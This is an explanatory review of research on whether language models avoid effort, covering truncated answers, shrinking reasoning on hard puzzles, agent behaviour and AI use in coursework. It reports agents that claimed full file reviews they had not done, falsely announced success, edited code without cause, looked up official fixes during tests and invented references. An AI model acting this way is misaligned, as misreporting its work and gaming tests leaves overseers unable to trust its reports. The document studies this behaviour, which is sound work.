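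Given the same amount of training text, the networks trained on the longer working did better on new maps, despite training on about a third fewer maps. Length alone did not help, since accuracy fell slightly when the researchers wrote every step of the efficient working twice. Alberghi and colleagues suggest that the inefficient method is easier to predict because each step usually continues the one before. Networks trained on it did give higher probabilities to the tokens they wrote. When the training examples explored routes in a random order, greedy decoding produced 62 steps on average, compared with 43 in the examples.

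These networks had 28.5 million parameters and learned only this task, so the result may not carry over to chat assistants. Still, as in the rabbit problem, the most predictable worked solution was also the most laborious.

### Answers that stop early

Users complain that chat assistants leave out parts of what they asked for. The model may be unable to do the rest, or post-training may have made it brief whatever the user asks. The claim that a model avoids effort is narrower. It means that the model can do the work a request calls for, but skips it more often the more effort it takes.

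In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model three requests: a physics question with several parts, a list of at least eight items and a 1,000-word essay. They report only five results, three from GPT-4o and two from DeepSeek, and all five answers were incomplete. GPT-4o wrote 326 words of the essay and DeepSeek wrote 130. GPT-4o also listed only five items.

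When Ma and Liu added an instruction to be as detailed as possible, the essays grew to 988 and 712 words. GPT-4o was therefore able to write the full essay but had not done so. The same instruction shortened GPT-4o's list slightly, from 299 words to 269. Ma and Liu suggest that training on human ratings had taught the models to be concise, but they did not test this. They also raised the temperature when they added the instruction, so the instruction may not explain the whole change.

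Five answers are too few to estimate how often models leave things out. Training to be brief could also explain the omissions as well as avoidance of effort could, because the experiment did not compare omissions of the same length that would take different amounts of work to fix.

### Short and long versions of tedious work

A test in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it compares two kinds of work at the same length. Twenty models chose between a task and a version twice as long, then did the one they chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues.

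At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. The difference was larger in more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A general habit of brevity would not explain the difference, because it should shorten creative work just as much. Among the models that always reason before answering, the more capable ones also tended to choose longer creative tasks.

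This is the most direct evidence that models avoid some kinds of work, but it has another possible explanation. Each added conversion gives a model another chance to make a definite mistake, which is much less likely with an added metaphor. Models trained to be accurate might choose the shorter list for that reason. The test also allowed models to do less, so it does not show that they would skip conversions a user had asked for. Tedious work also differs from hard work, so Claude Mythos Preview, which favoured difficult tasks in Anthropic's tests, could still avoid tedious ones such as sorting words.

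### Reasoning that gets shorter on the hardest puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) that reasoning models wrote less when puzzles became very hard. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which discs move between pegs one at a time and never onto a smaller disc. A puzzle with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

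As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning. Then their accuracy fell to nearly zero, and around the same point their reasoning became shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. The drop in length was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. It looks like giving up, and many people took the paper as proof that these models cannot really reason.

Accuracy can collapse even if the models don't reduce their effort. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake completes 31 moves 73% of the time, but 255 moves only 8% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models the full solution procedure, which did not help. This suggests the models had trouble carrying out a long series of moves, even when they did not need to find a method.

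In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the test did not separate the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long answer. The models had to list every move, and one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, they nearly always succeeded, though the number of trials was small. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, have no solution.

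The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves them out. The objection about length is weaker. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit of 64,000, but most models failed before they reached nine discs. Shojaee and colleagues add in the revised version that with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255. Saving space does not by itself explain an illegal move at that point. The short programs show that models could produce the method as code, but not that they could carry out each move correctly themselves.

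Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight discs. On solvable river crossings, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It did worst and used the most tokens with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few workable crossings.

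In the Tower of Hanoi, the model used more tokens per request as the puzzle got harder, then fewer once it was beyond the model's ability. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of the model work on the puzzle together. The copies kept writing at length, but often moved discs back and forth without making progress.

The best-supported explanation is therefore that the models couldn't solve the puzzles, at least when the solutions were long lists of moves. They may also have stopped early once they were failing, but none of these studies showed that they would have succeeded if they had continued, so reasoning less about a puzzle they couldn't solve could be a sensible use of tokens.

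### Reasoning length in 2026 models

Newer models usually write more when a problem is harder. Essentially every model tested on *GIM* (2026), a set of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, showed this pattern. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested models on translating logic into a form that a computer can check. In that test, Claude Opus 4.6 typically used four to six times as many reasoning tokens on items it got wrong as on those it got right.

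There are exceptions among problems that models nearly always fail to solve. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorted mathematics problems into four levels. From the lowest level to the highest, the average length of failed attempts fell from 79,100 tokens to 54,800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 101,700 to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper interprets this as models abandoning each line of reasoning sooner. That may be right, but even the shorter attempts were as long as a short novel. Across all its attempts, not only the failed ones, Kimi K2.6 wrote somewhat more at the highest level than at the lowest.

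Comparing one model with another is even less informative, because a short piece of reasoning can mean that the problem was easy for the model. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive versions of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-6 Astra did best and used an average of 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32%.

It can also reflect a setting, since many developers now let users choose how much effort a model puts into a task. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared these settings on eight models and four sets of tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. If models saved effort whenever they could, a high setting should add little on such easy tasks. On software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost per task rose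 from $0.27 at the low setting to $1.24 at extra-high. Much of the extra work was checking, which often made no difference to the result.

Higher effort also led to more of one shortcut, looking up the answer. Each repair task used a copy of a real software project, and the project's saved history could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. At extra-high effort, the model still tried to look up an answer online on 68.2% of tasks, and its success rate fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

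The model looked for an existing fix and so skipped the work that the test was meant to measure, although a working programmer would be right to look for one. It did this most when it was using the most tokens, so a model can take a shortcut without saving effort.

### Files that agents never opened

An agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task, leaves a record of its actions that researchers can compare with its final report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example to check a billing service for security problems. Every set fit in the model's context, the text it can take in at once. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

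Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files. The table shows five of the models.

| | Opened every file | Misleading reports among incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% |
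| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 76% |

The models were probably able to open most of the files they left unopened, since opening a file is easy and eleven of the twelve models opened every file in some runs. In a second experiment with six of the models, telling them to delegate parts of the review to copies of themselves increased the share of complete runs. Training models to be brief probably does not explain the unopened files either, since it would shorten the report and not the reading, unless training had also discouraged models from using their tools.

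The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that post-training rewards a convincing report whether or not the work behind it is complete, as in reward gaming. Reading takes more effort as the number of files grows, but claiming to have read a file always takes little. They did not test this explanation. They made the reviews demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so 67.9% is not a rate for agents' work in general.

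Agents sometimes make false reports even when they haven't skipped work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but had put the result in the wrong place. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents falsely claimed success more often on easier tasks, after exploring very little.

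Agents also do unnecessary work. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini reports of software bugs that did not exist, where the right response was to leave the code alone. The model left it alone 61.5% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at the highest setting, a difference that could be due to chance. In the remaining cases it changed the code anyway. Saving effort cannot explain those edits, but a tendency to produce something that looks like a finished task could explain both the edits and the unopened files.

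To tell whether agents are avoiding effort or mainly aiming for a report that looks complete, researchers could keep the same review and vary only how long each file takes to read. Agents that avoid effort should skip the long files more often. Agents that mainly aim for a report that looks complete should open more files when they know someone will check the record, however long the files are.

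## Coursework that students hand to AI

Ding uses the path of least resistance to address what take-home work teachers should set when students can give it to a chatbot. An analysis hosted by UNESCO and guidelines from several universities recommend open-ended assignments, on the assumption that AI struggles with original thought. Ding argues that open-ended assignments are easier for AI, because the model can choose a problem it already knows.

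### Three data science courses

Ding proposes two changes to take-home work. The first is to link the problems, so that each answer becomes the input to the next problem. Ding argues that models get worse as the number of reasoning steps grows, and that a long chain of work may not fit in a model's context. The second is to make projects "semi-open", with a specified dataset or problem and a definite measure of success, such as a score above 90% on held-out test data.

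The evidence is the grades of 117 students in three courses at a large research university. All three allowed AI for take-home work.

| Course | Students | Average on homework and knowledge checks | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive Analytics, autumn 2024 | 34 | 93.3 | Open project: 91.5 |
| Python for Data Science and AI, spring 2025 | 41 | 90.6 | Proctored exams: 62.8 |
| Predictive Analytics, autumn 2025 | 42 | 92.7 | Linked project: 89.7 or 78.6 |

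Only the Python course had proctored exams, which students took without AI. In that course, 90% of students scored at least 90 on the take-home knowledge checks, but only 5% did so on the exams. Ding calls the gap an AI inflation effect.

In the 2024 version of Predictive Analytics, students chose their own topic, data and methods for the final project, though Ding expected them to use figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2008 to 2023. Most independently picked widely used inflation data, and many worked with smaller or less varied datasets than Ding had hoped. In 2025 Ding limited the topic, set a minimum amount of data, required certain modelling techniques and added a series of linked questions. Students then used larger datasets and a wider range of techniques.

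### From an open assignment to a familiar problem

Ding's argument against open projects has roughly these steps:

1. An open assignment leaves the choice of problem to the model.
2. The model picks a problem that resembles its training data.
3. It can solve that problem with memorised patterns instead of hard reasoning.
4. It would do worse on a problem that the teacher had picked.
5. So a good grade on an open project says less about the student than a good grade on a specified one.

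The first step holds only if the student gives the model the assignment without adding anything. A student who asks for help with an analysis of local bus delays has already chosen the topic.

The claim that models pick familiar problems has good indirect support, since they converge strongly on the same answers when a request leaves the choice open. But those tests asked for things like trees and metaphors, not datasets. The tests with ciphers and altered puzzles also give some support for the third step, since models of the time did better on familiar versions.

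The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which is the most doubtful. Specifying a problem makes it harder for a model only if the model can't already solve problems of that kind, and Ding says only that the problem "may" lie outside the training data. A clear measure of success can help an agent, which can run its program, read the score and revise until it passes. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) recommends that teachers run this kind of loop before grading, so that students don't get extra credit for what the loop would have produced anyway.

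### The three studies behind the claim

Ding cites three works for the statement that models consistently follow the path of least resistance. Tang and colleagues' study of planted cues supports only the claim that models in 2023 picked up accidental patterns from a prompt. Sanyal and colleagues, whose title supplied the phrase, come closest to supporting Ding's statement. They show that rewards can teach a model a shortcut, but the shortcut was not text the model was already likely to produce. Huang and colleagues study what models memorise rather than what they tend to write.

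None of the three papers let a model choose its own problem or tested a model on coursework. Together they show that models can exploit cues, rewards and repetition under particular conditions, but not that they do so "consistently".

### What the grades leave open

Ding did not test a model or measure how much each student used AI. Students in the Python course scored 26 points lower on exams than on homework, but exams are usually timed and often harder, and students did worse on exams than on homework before chatbots existed. To attribute the gap to AI, Ding would need a comparison, such as grades from the same course before 2022.

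Likewise, students might well have chosen inflation data without AI's help. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the main US inflation index, and prices had been in the news for much of the three years before the course. Ding partly allows for this, writing that open tasks seem to encourage the easiest path and that AI "may" strengthen the effect.

The two versions of Predictive Analytics had different students, and AI models improved in the year between them. The 2025 instructions also required more data and particular techniques, which helps explain why students used them.

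The results for the 2025 project are also inconsistent. The text gives an average of 78.58 and a standard deviation of 30.42, but the summary table gives 89.66 and 21.93. The average fell from 2024 by 13 points according to the text, more than twice the standard error (the typical size of chance variation in such a difference), but by only 2 points according to the table, less than half the standard error. Ding notes that the larger drop from homework to project grades in 2025 was not statistically significant.

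Ding takes the wider spread of grades as a sign that the linked project distinguished better between students. But if five students had handed in nothing and the other 37 had each scored 89, the average would have been 78.4 and the standard deviation about 29, close to the figures in the text.

The best evidence for linked projects comes from the Python course, where project grades had a correlation of 0.925 with exam grades, compared with 0.671 for the knowledge checks. This shows that students who did well on the projects also tended to do well on the exams, but it doesn't show whether AI could do the projects. The correlation would be the same if AI had added 20 points to everyone's project grade.

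The abstract adds that separate assignments correlated at 0.954 with linked projects and 0.726 with exams. If all these figures describe the same students, they can't all be right, because assignment and exam grades that both correlate this closely with project grades must have a correlation of at least 0.77 with each other.

### A whole course done by ChatGPT

A more direct test is to give a model the coursework and grade the result. Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025), in *The Lazy Student's Dream*, did this with 115 pieces of work from an aerospace control course in autumn 2024. They used the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and imitated a student who makes as little effort as possible. These are its scores when they pasted in the relevant lecture notes as well as the questions:

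| | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Exams | 89.7% | 84.8% |
| Projects | 64.3% | 81.0% |

ChatGPT did worst on the open-ended projects, the opposite of what Ding's argument predicts. But the projects asked students to program controllers and analyse their behaviour, which left more freedom in method than in topic, so they don't test what happens when a model can choose any problem. ChatGPT's code lost marks because its parts didn't fit together and it didn't handle errors, and ChatGPT also did worse on homework questions that combined several concepts. Both results support Ding's case for linked problems, at least for a model that is now more than two years old.

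On the final exam, ChatGPT scored 97.4% on new variants of homework problems and 86.5% on a written part that mostly repeated midterm problems with small changes. It had scored 89.8% on the midterms. Unlike in the problem about two cars driving apart, the original method still seems to work for most of these altered questions, so a model that had learned the method could apply it.

### Personalised assignments

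According to *ACM COMPUTE 2025 Best Practices Track Proceedings* (2025), teachers discussing AI-proof assignments suggested personalised tasks, in-house tools that public AI systems don't know, and modular design. Ding considers modular design the most vulnerable.

In *ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments*, Kaltchenko and Tiwana (2026) tried to design AI-resistant homework for a course on Qiskit, a toolkit for programming quantum computers. Their three assignments gave each student different starting values, required students to run their circuits and reflect on the results, and hid the reference answers. The researchers then gave the assignment files to ChatGPT in 150 separate sessions, 50 per assignment, and it passed every time.

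The nine sessions with full records used GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, and the only obstacles in them were practical. Eight of the nine programs stopped at first because a drawing package was missing, and each took one follow-up to fix.

Personalisation failed because it changed the numbers but not the problem. One assignment applied the quantum Fourier transform and then reversed it, so the correct output was the same as the input, and ChatGPT could give it without running anything. The automatic graders checked the results, but they checked the reflections only for presence or length, so a pass did not mean the reflections were good.

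Kaltchenko and Tiwana used one version of each assignment throughout. With no failures in 50 attempts, the true failure rate on each version is probably below about 6%, but the test doesn't cover other versions or assignments with a different structure.

### Rare programming languages

Setting homework in a programming language that few people use makes it even less familiar. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 ordinary programming problems in deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single character, and Shakespeare programs read like scenes from a play. GitHub, a site for sharing code, has about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, 2,000 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. The top models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of the strange languages, even after receiving error messages and revising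 up to five times.

That looks like strong support for unfamiliar tools as a defence. But the languages are difficult by design as well as rare, and the result did not hold once models worked as agents. In Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, agents could run their programs as often as they liked and submit up to three solutions to each problem. Here are the results for GPT-5.4 at its extra-high effort setting:

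| Language | Single answer | Working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate their Brainfuck code. When Sharma and colleagues banned this, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of the 80 problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 64 to 27. The agents were falling back on what they knew, but here that worked well. Weaker agents still struggled, with Claude Haiku 4.5 averaging 25% across the four languages.

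An obscure programming language may therefore defeat a chatbot that answers in a single attempt, but not a strong agent that can run the code. A teacher can't easily withhold the interpreter, because students need it to run their own code.

Courses normally use less obscure languages. Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, tested nine models on ten homework assignments in OCaml, a language much rarer than Python. The best models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, got the top grade on about 70% to 74% of problems. Models generally do better on introductory Python problems, but the OCaml problems were different and were also graded on code quality, so the gap may not come from the language.

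*Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025) tested students on writing programs in Dafny, a language that checks whether code meets a formal specification. Their average grade was 17.4 with ChatGPT's help and 9.4 without it. ChatGPT seemed better at writing the code than the specifications, which the study attributes to the fact that online code rarely includes specifications.

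### Essays and literature reviews

The BBC's *AI can beat university students, study suggests* describes a test in which researchers submitted AI-written exam answers and essays without telling the markers. The AI work scored higher than real students' work in first- and second-year modules but lower in third-year ones. That was in 2024, and models have improved greatly since.

The sources in a literature review have to exist, and fluent writing can't ensure that. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science. They checked about 330,000 references against databases and the web, and half appeared to be invented. The rate was 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. It also rose with the claimed publication year, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025.

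Invented references are a good example of likely text replacing true text. Xu and colleagues found one in a published paper. It credited "Alex Brown and James Wilson" with an article in the "Journal of Software Engineering", and every part of it is plausible. Whether the model took a shortcut depends on what else it could have done. A model without a search engine can't look up a source, but it could say that it doesn't know one. Turning on online search made no consistent difference in the study, but a model that can search might not do so.

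The rates depend heavily on the request. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 invented 18% of its references, a far lower share than GPT-5 did in the later test. Xu and colleagues asked for 10 to 30 references at once, which may lead a model to invent some to fill the list. The figures predate the leading models of late 2026.

When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests, the real references that came up most often were famous papers, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a widely used network for analysing images. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* also cites research finding that models favour highly cited papers even more than human authors do. Students in a class that relies on AI for its reading lists could therefore cite nearly all the same papers in their reviews, even if every paper is real.

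Professional researchers have also let invented references into their papers. In *GhostCite*, the share of papers with at least one invalid reference at eight leading conferences rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 invented references in 53 papers from one conference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found more non-existent references in fields where researchers seemed to use AI more for writing. When a model's invented source reaches the final draft, the writer has usually not checked it, and 41.5% of the authors surveyed by Xu and colleagues admitted to copying reference entries without checking them.

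### Do linked assignments still resist AI?

Ding is right that errors can build up along a chain. A model that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time would average 90% on five separate problems, but it would complete a chain of five only 59% of the time. If it could detect a failed step and had one retry per step, with the same chance of success, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the whole chain 95%. Ding recommends a checkpoint at every stage to make the assignment more resistant to AI, but an agent could use the same checkpoints to correct its mistakes.

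Ding thinks the weakness of language models at multi-step work is built into their design and unlikely to go away as they get bigger. The evidence for this includes the puzzle study by Shojaee and colleagues, in which models had to write out long lists of moves themselves. Agents can avoid having to do this by running programs and saving intermediate results. *Position* (2026) reports that by June 2026, coding agents were increasingly taking on software work that lasts several days, under human supervision.

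The closest test to a linked data science project is *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), in which agents tried to reproduce the results of 54 papers. A paper counted as reproduced only if the agent got every task right. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 78.0% of the papers, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex reproduced 35.8%. The agents worked from the papers' own data and code where these were available, so a student project that starts without them could be harder. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), where agents built whole software projects, Codex with GPT-5 scored 80 on easier projects that came with some code and 72 on harder ones that it had to build from scratch.

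Agents still fail at much ordinary work. In *EverydayBench* (November 2026), the best agents fully completed 54.55% of 77 everyday digital tasks. The best agent in *Mind the Gap* (2026) scored 68.8% on an office-software exam, against a reference score of 95.5%, and lost marks on details such as exact colour values and style names. A teacher could mark strictly on such details, but a student could correct many of them without understanding the rest of the work.

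At a workshop for computing teachers in July 2026, one participant said that AI-resistant programming assignments were no longer possible. Another replied that they were possible but might last only a semester. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) also describes a course built on an idea similar to Ding's. The instructor had noticed that models handled two closely connected concerns badly, so students working on a large commercial system had to divide the task before giving parts of it to AI. The students still used AI for much of the work, and they practised breaking down a problem.

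Linking problems may therefore lower AI's grade, but it no longer prevents a student from handing over the whole assignment. Researchers could measure how much linking still hinders AI by giving a current agent the same problems in linked and separate versions, but none of these studies did so.

### Good homework and poor exam results

A student who hands an assignment to a model takes a shortcut even if the model does every step properly. The model can also take a shortcut when the student doesn't, for example by checking only half of a dataset after a student who wants to learn asks it to check the whole thing. A careful grader can catch the incomplete check but can't tell from correct homework who did the thinking.

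The best evidence on this comes from Chinese schools, where Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 for up to 30 months for *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*. They grouped AI users by the month they started, then compared each group's change in scores from the month before with the change over the same period among pupils who never used AI. After six months, AI users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%.

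Unlike Ding's data, these figures separate AI users from non-users and show how both groups changed. The comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI. But pupils chose when to start using it, and some may have started because they were already losing interest in school. Pupils also reported their own starting dates.

The losses were concentrated among the 81% of AI users who appeared to be outsourcing their homework. They finished it much faster than even the fastest non-users and scored about as high as the AI tools of the time would have. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well as them in exams. Strömberg and colleagues found no difference in earlier achievement that would explain this, though pupils who keep working when they don't have to may differ in other ways. The Economist, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Boosted Homework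 Scores, Then Exam Scores Dropped* (2026), adds that high homework scores used to predict good exam results but now tend to go with worse ones.

Some studies of essays found no such harm. In *Evaluating the impact of ChatGPT on student performance* (Baines, Patrao and colleagues, 2026), students who had used ChatGPT for one essay also scored higher on the next, which they wrote without it. *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, from Lund University, compared students who used no AI, students who used it to revise their own draft, and students who had it write the first draft. Course grades differed little between the groups, and those who revised with AI did slightly better than those who used none. The Lund students chose their own method, so stronger students may have preferred to write their own draft first.

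AI-assisted work can also be poor and still earn good marks. Akbar and colleagues describe a programming course with 700 students and an open final project, which the instructor graded mainly on a written explanation and a short video. More students than before failed the in-person tests. The instructor thought students had convinced themselves they were learning, and later found that the project code was bad and did not meet the specification.

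Students may be unable to spot such problems. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), 18 pairs of students had agents build applications with a median length of 11,115 lines. In a survey, 61% of the students said they could write instructions that would get the result they wanted, but only 36% thought they could judge whether the code was correct.

Kaltchenko and Tiwana recommend that teachers ask students to explain their work aloud or modify it under supervision, but tested neither method. Oral questions can be unfair to honest students. Some teachers at the July workshop had seen students who had done their own work break down when asked what would happen if part of it were different.
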